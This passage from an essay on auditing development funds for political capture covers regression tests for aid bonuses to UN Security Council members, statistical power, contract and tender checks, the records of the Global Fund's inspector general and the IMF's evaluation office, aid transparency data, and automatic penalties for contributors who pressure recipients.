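If *b* is 0.10, countries received about 10.5 percent more, relative to the formula, in years when they were Council members than in other years. The auditor can run the same regression with days of delay or waivers as the outcome. For a fund that depends on an AI company, "member" could instead mark the years when a country was investigating that company.

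A positive *b* is stronger evidence of capture if, as with American aid, the extra money coincides with the country's term and grows when the Council has important decisions to make. Kuziemko and Werker grouped the election year with the two years of service and compared them with the three years before and after. An auditor could do the same, but should date each payment by when officials decided on it, because the study's UN figures, which recorded money paid out, rose and fell later than its American figures, which recorded commitments. The study's data are public, so an auditor can practise on them first.

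A country might also receive more money during its term for reasons other than capture. A war in the region might bring it a conflict top-up, or a new government might both campaign for a seat and get better at spending grants, which would legitimately earn the country more money if the fund rewards fast spending. The auditor can test these explanations by checking whether non-members with similar wars or spending records got the same treatment. As with bilateral aid, alignment and trade are harder to interpret than membership.

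The country effect also hides favouritism that stays constant over time. If a fund overpaid an ally by 20 percent every year, the country effect would account for the whole overpayment and *b* would be zero. The auditor therefore also needs to compare allies with similar non-allies, even though such countries differ in many other ways.

Averages can also hide favours that went only to some countries in some years, like those Foncillas and colleagues found. Splitting the data helps, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real favouritism, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The auditor should publish the list of tests before seeing the data.

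### How small a favour would show up

Suppose the unexplained part of the regression has a spread (standard deviation) of 0.3, so payments typically miss the prediction by around 30 percent, and the data include 50 country-years of Council membership. If there are plenty of non-member years for comparison, the standard error of *b* is about:

0.3 ÷ √50 = 0.042

Researchers often want 80 percent power, meaning that they would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. At the 5 percent significance level, that takes an effect of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power):

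2.8 × 0.042 = 0.119, and e^0.119 = 1.126

The auditor could therefore reliably detect a bonus of 12 to 13 percent. For a country due $100 million a year, that is more than $12 million. The auditor would miss a 5 percent bonus about four times out of five.

Large favours need much less data. For the 59 percent increase that Kuziemko and Werker estimated in American aid, the number of country-years is:

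(2.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.466)² = 3.2, or four after rounding up

I wouldn't accuse anyone based on four country-years. They might come from two countries serving one term each, and a single earthquake could produce the same result.

These figures depend heavily on the fund having a formula. Kuziemko and Werker had roughly 300 country-years of membership, yet their standard error was 0.239. American aid followed no formula and often jumped between zero and millions of dollars, so the unexplained spread in their data was nearly 4. With a spread that large, 50 country-years would reliably detect only a bonus of about 350 percent or more. This alone makes a published formula worth having, even if officials sometimes depart from it.

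Avaria's second year on the Council adds less information to the test than a new country would, because whatever raised its payment in the first year is probably still there. If the errors in the two years of a term have a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises by half, the standard error becomes 0.052 and the smallest reliably detectable bonus is about 16 percent. If the two errors are identical, the auditor effectively has 25 observations, and that bonus is 18 percent. Identical errors are likely in a fund that sets allocations for three years at a time, because one decision then determines several yearly payments.

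The usual correction is to calculate standard errors that allow for correlation within each country, as Kuziemko and Werker did. These estimates can be unreliable when only a few countries have served on the Council. An alternative is to randomly reassign the Council terms among recipients in the same region thousands of times and count how often this produces a gap as large as the real one.

If about seven of the ten elected members receive money from the fund at any time, collecting 50 country-years of data takes seven years, so a new fund will have to rely on the other steps at first.

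### Contracts and the paper record

For contracts, the auditor needs a benchmark, because firms from rich contributor countries win many contracts everywhere. One option is the share those firms win when the same ministries spend their own money. Suppose a contributor's firms normally win 40 percent of such contracts but win 12 of the 20 that the fund pays for. They would win 12 or more by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the result is suspicious but proves little. A shared language or past dealings could also explain it, as McLean's results suggest.

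An auditor may be able to settle whether a fund has been captured by checking its tender files for a single bidder, a specification that changed shortly before the deadline, or a price that rose after the award. If the fund has corporate money, the auditor also has to trace ownership, since a contract for a contributor's cloud partner may also benefit the contributor.

If a large fund has too many exceptions to read them all, an auditor could read all the big ones and a random sample of the rest. If 5 percent of the small exceptions were improper, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The auditor should also sample requests that staff refused and items that dropped off the board's agenda, because a punished country is more likely to appear there.

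The records an auditor needs are sometimes missing. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found in its review of the Fund's euro crisis lending that staff had prepared some documents on sensitive issues outside the regular channels. A fund's charter could require staff to record every contact in which a contributor mentions a particular country, and let the auditor report a missing record as a finding in itself.

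### Threats that succeed

Suppose a contributor tells Malawi's foreign minister that next year's payment will be late unless Malawi changes its vote at the United Nations. Malawi changes its vote, and the money arrives on time and in full, so the ratio of the amount paid to the amount the formula requires is exactly 1. Payments change only when a recipient refuses and the contributor carries out the threat, so a record of full, on-time payments could mean either that nobody makes threats or that every recipient gives in.

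The auditor could check whether recipients' votes shift in the months before a renewal, but votes shift for many reasons, so it would be more useful to give ministers and staff a confidential way to report demands. The auditor could also interview officials when they leave office and have less to lose. Even so, a minister who gave in has a good reason to keep quiet, because reporting the threat means admitting to having traded the country's vote. The pressure on Zambia came to light through a leaked memo, and the auditor can't count on leaks. It's safer to make payments so automatic that nobody would believe a threat to stop them.

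### What inspectors and evaluators have achieved

The Global Fund's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) is good at finding ordinary fraud. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an organisation in Malawi that used fake vehicle invoices during mosquito-spraying campaigns in 2020 and 2021. The organisation dismissed the staff involved, stopped dealing with the suppliers and tightened its controls. The OIG has 52 full-time staff and reports to the board through the board's audit and finance committee. It stated that nobody interfered with its work in 2025.

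The OIG's investigation reports took 33 months on average, against a target of 20, partly because a few complex cases dragged on. A finding about political pressure that takes that long may arrive after the vote and the contract are over and the government concerned has left office. Management is also slow to act on what it agrees with the OIG. Over three years, it completed only 20 percent of agreed actions by their due date, against a target of 60 percent. Many were finished late, and the number still open fell from 76 to 54 in the year to March 2026.

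The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office has examined political pressure more directly, with mixed results. In 2016 it recommended procedures to minimise political intervention in the IMF's technical analysis. *IMF rebuked over role in troika* (2016), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reports that the managing director, Christine Lagarde, supported independent analysis in principle but did "not accept the premise of the recommendation". She argued that the evaluators had failed to show a need for new procedures. An unnamed IMF official had admitted to "extraordinary pressure from the Europeans" over Greece.

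The evaluators learned more in 2024, when they examined unusually large loans. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over-optimism* (2025), they found that the IMF's case-by-case approach had exposed it to pressure to lend even when success was unlikely. One such loan was the $57 billion for Argentina in 2018, which a former American representative at the IMF saw as important for US influence in the region.

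This time the board endorsed most of the recommendations, but the remedy has been slow. *Management Implementation Plan for the IEO Evaluation* (Sbrancia, Ari and Yackovlev, 2025) promised most of the short-term steps by the IMF's 2026 annual meetings and postponed the main review of the lending policy until another review had finished. In one useful step, the IMF plans to choose who evaluates a loan afterwards by drawing several candidates mechanically from a list and having a committee choose among them, which makes it harder to pick a friendly evaluator.

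The evaluators also suggested a clause that would let the IMF openly depart from its criteria for strategic or political reasons. Many board members had reservations, and a former IMF general counsel warned that the clause could become a loophole. An auditor could trace an open exception much more easily than an optimistic forecast written to justify the same loan, but governments might ask for exceptions more often.

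Some IMF findings have led to prompt changes. After a 2022 review of its internal safeguards, the IMF reported that 85 percent of the planned actions were complete or on track by the end of 2023, and its internal auditors largely agreed. "On track" is a generous category, but the auditors' check makes the figure more believable. The general record is weaker. The Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluations continue to lack traction at IMF* (2018) describes an external review that found the evaluation office had too little influence inside the organisation. All three reviewers had been IMF directors, alternates or governors, so they are unlikely to have been biased against it.

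### What public data can add

Outsiders can repeat an auditor's work only if they have the data. The International Aid Transparency Initiative is a voluntary standard under which donors publish their budgets, payments and projects in a common format. The campaign group Publish What You Fund scores donors on how much they publish.

These scores sometimes lead to improvement. *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* (Forster, 2026) reports that Spain's aid agency gained 57.7 points out of 100 in the latest index, the largest rise so far, and that multilateral bodies took the top five places. But Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all fell. The US State Department fell from 48.6 in 2024 to 42.6, and Forster's group found no published policy explaining how the department decides where aid goes.

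The biggest gaps in those three donors' published data are in their spending plans, which matter a great deal for detecting leverage. Suppose a donor plans in January to give Malawi $50 million but pays only $30 million in December. Outsiders can see the cut only if the donor published its plan. Even then, public data seldom show why the donor changed its mind, so they are better for raising suspicions than for confirming them.

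Publish What You Fund (2025) cancelled the 2026 edition of the Aid Transparency Index because it could not raise $300,000. The group then revived it by charging organisations for accreditation, while still assessing the major bilateral donors that declined to pay, according to its *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process*. Charging the organisations it scores creates an obvious conflict of interest. A fund with an endowment could permanently set aside money for its auditor, so that neither management nor a contributor could cut the auditor's budget after an unwelcome report.

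### What should follow from a finding

The auditor should send each report to every board member and recipient government at the same time and publish it within, say, 30 days, removing only details that would endanger a witness. In 2025 the Global Fund's inspector general closed eight proven cases without a public report, because the harm was small or others had already dealt with the problem. Not publishing is sensible for a forged invoice, but the auditor should always publish evidence of political pressure, since other recipients may have faced the same demand.

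Some consequences should follow without a board vote, because the contributor at fault may have enough allies to block one:

| Finding | Automatic consequence |
|---|---|
| Wrong data or arithmetic | The fund corrects the amounts in the next payment |
| A political pattern, but no documents | Staff lose the power to adjust payments for one funding period while investigators look for the cause |
| A contract won through influence | The supplier repays its profit and cannot bid for five years |
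| A documented demand on a recipient | The contributor loses its vote for two years, and until it has made good any loss |

Funds need to reclaim money carefully, because the burden may fall on people who did nothing wrong. The Global Fund's *Recoveries Report* (2026) says that the fund has resolved 99 percent of the money it sought to reclaim because of its inspector general's findings. "Resolved" includes promises to repay and cuts to a country's future funding. Since the start of 2025 the fund has approved fourteen such cuts, mostly for debts that did not arise from those findings, and often at two dollars for every dollar owed. The cuts total $25.9 million for debts of $13.3 million. South Africa lost $2.8 million over a debt of $1.4 million left by an organisation that no longer runs its grants. The threat of a double penalty encourages governments to pay, but the Global Fund warns that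 these cuts shift the burden onto later programmes.

If a contributor had obtained Avaria's extra $22 million as a favour, taking it back from Avarian households would punish the wrong people. The fund could instead repay Costria from its reserve and bill the contributor. It probably couldn't force a government to pay, any more than UNESCO could, but it could withhold that government's vote until it paid. The amount billed should follow a fixed rule. The Global Fund considers "relevant business and political implications" when it decides how much to reclaim, and under a similar policy a powerful contributor would be well placed to argue that its case was politically sensitive.

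No large fund appears to take away a contributor's vote as a penalty for pressuring a recipient, so nobody knows how governments would react. Some might leave the fund, and a rival might forge a document to get a contributor suspended. A small panel drawn by lot from a pool of retired judges could have 60 days to confirm that the contributor made the alleged demand before the penalty took effect. The panel should not accept a regression as proof, because it will sometimes produce a false alarm even when the fund is honest.
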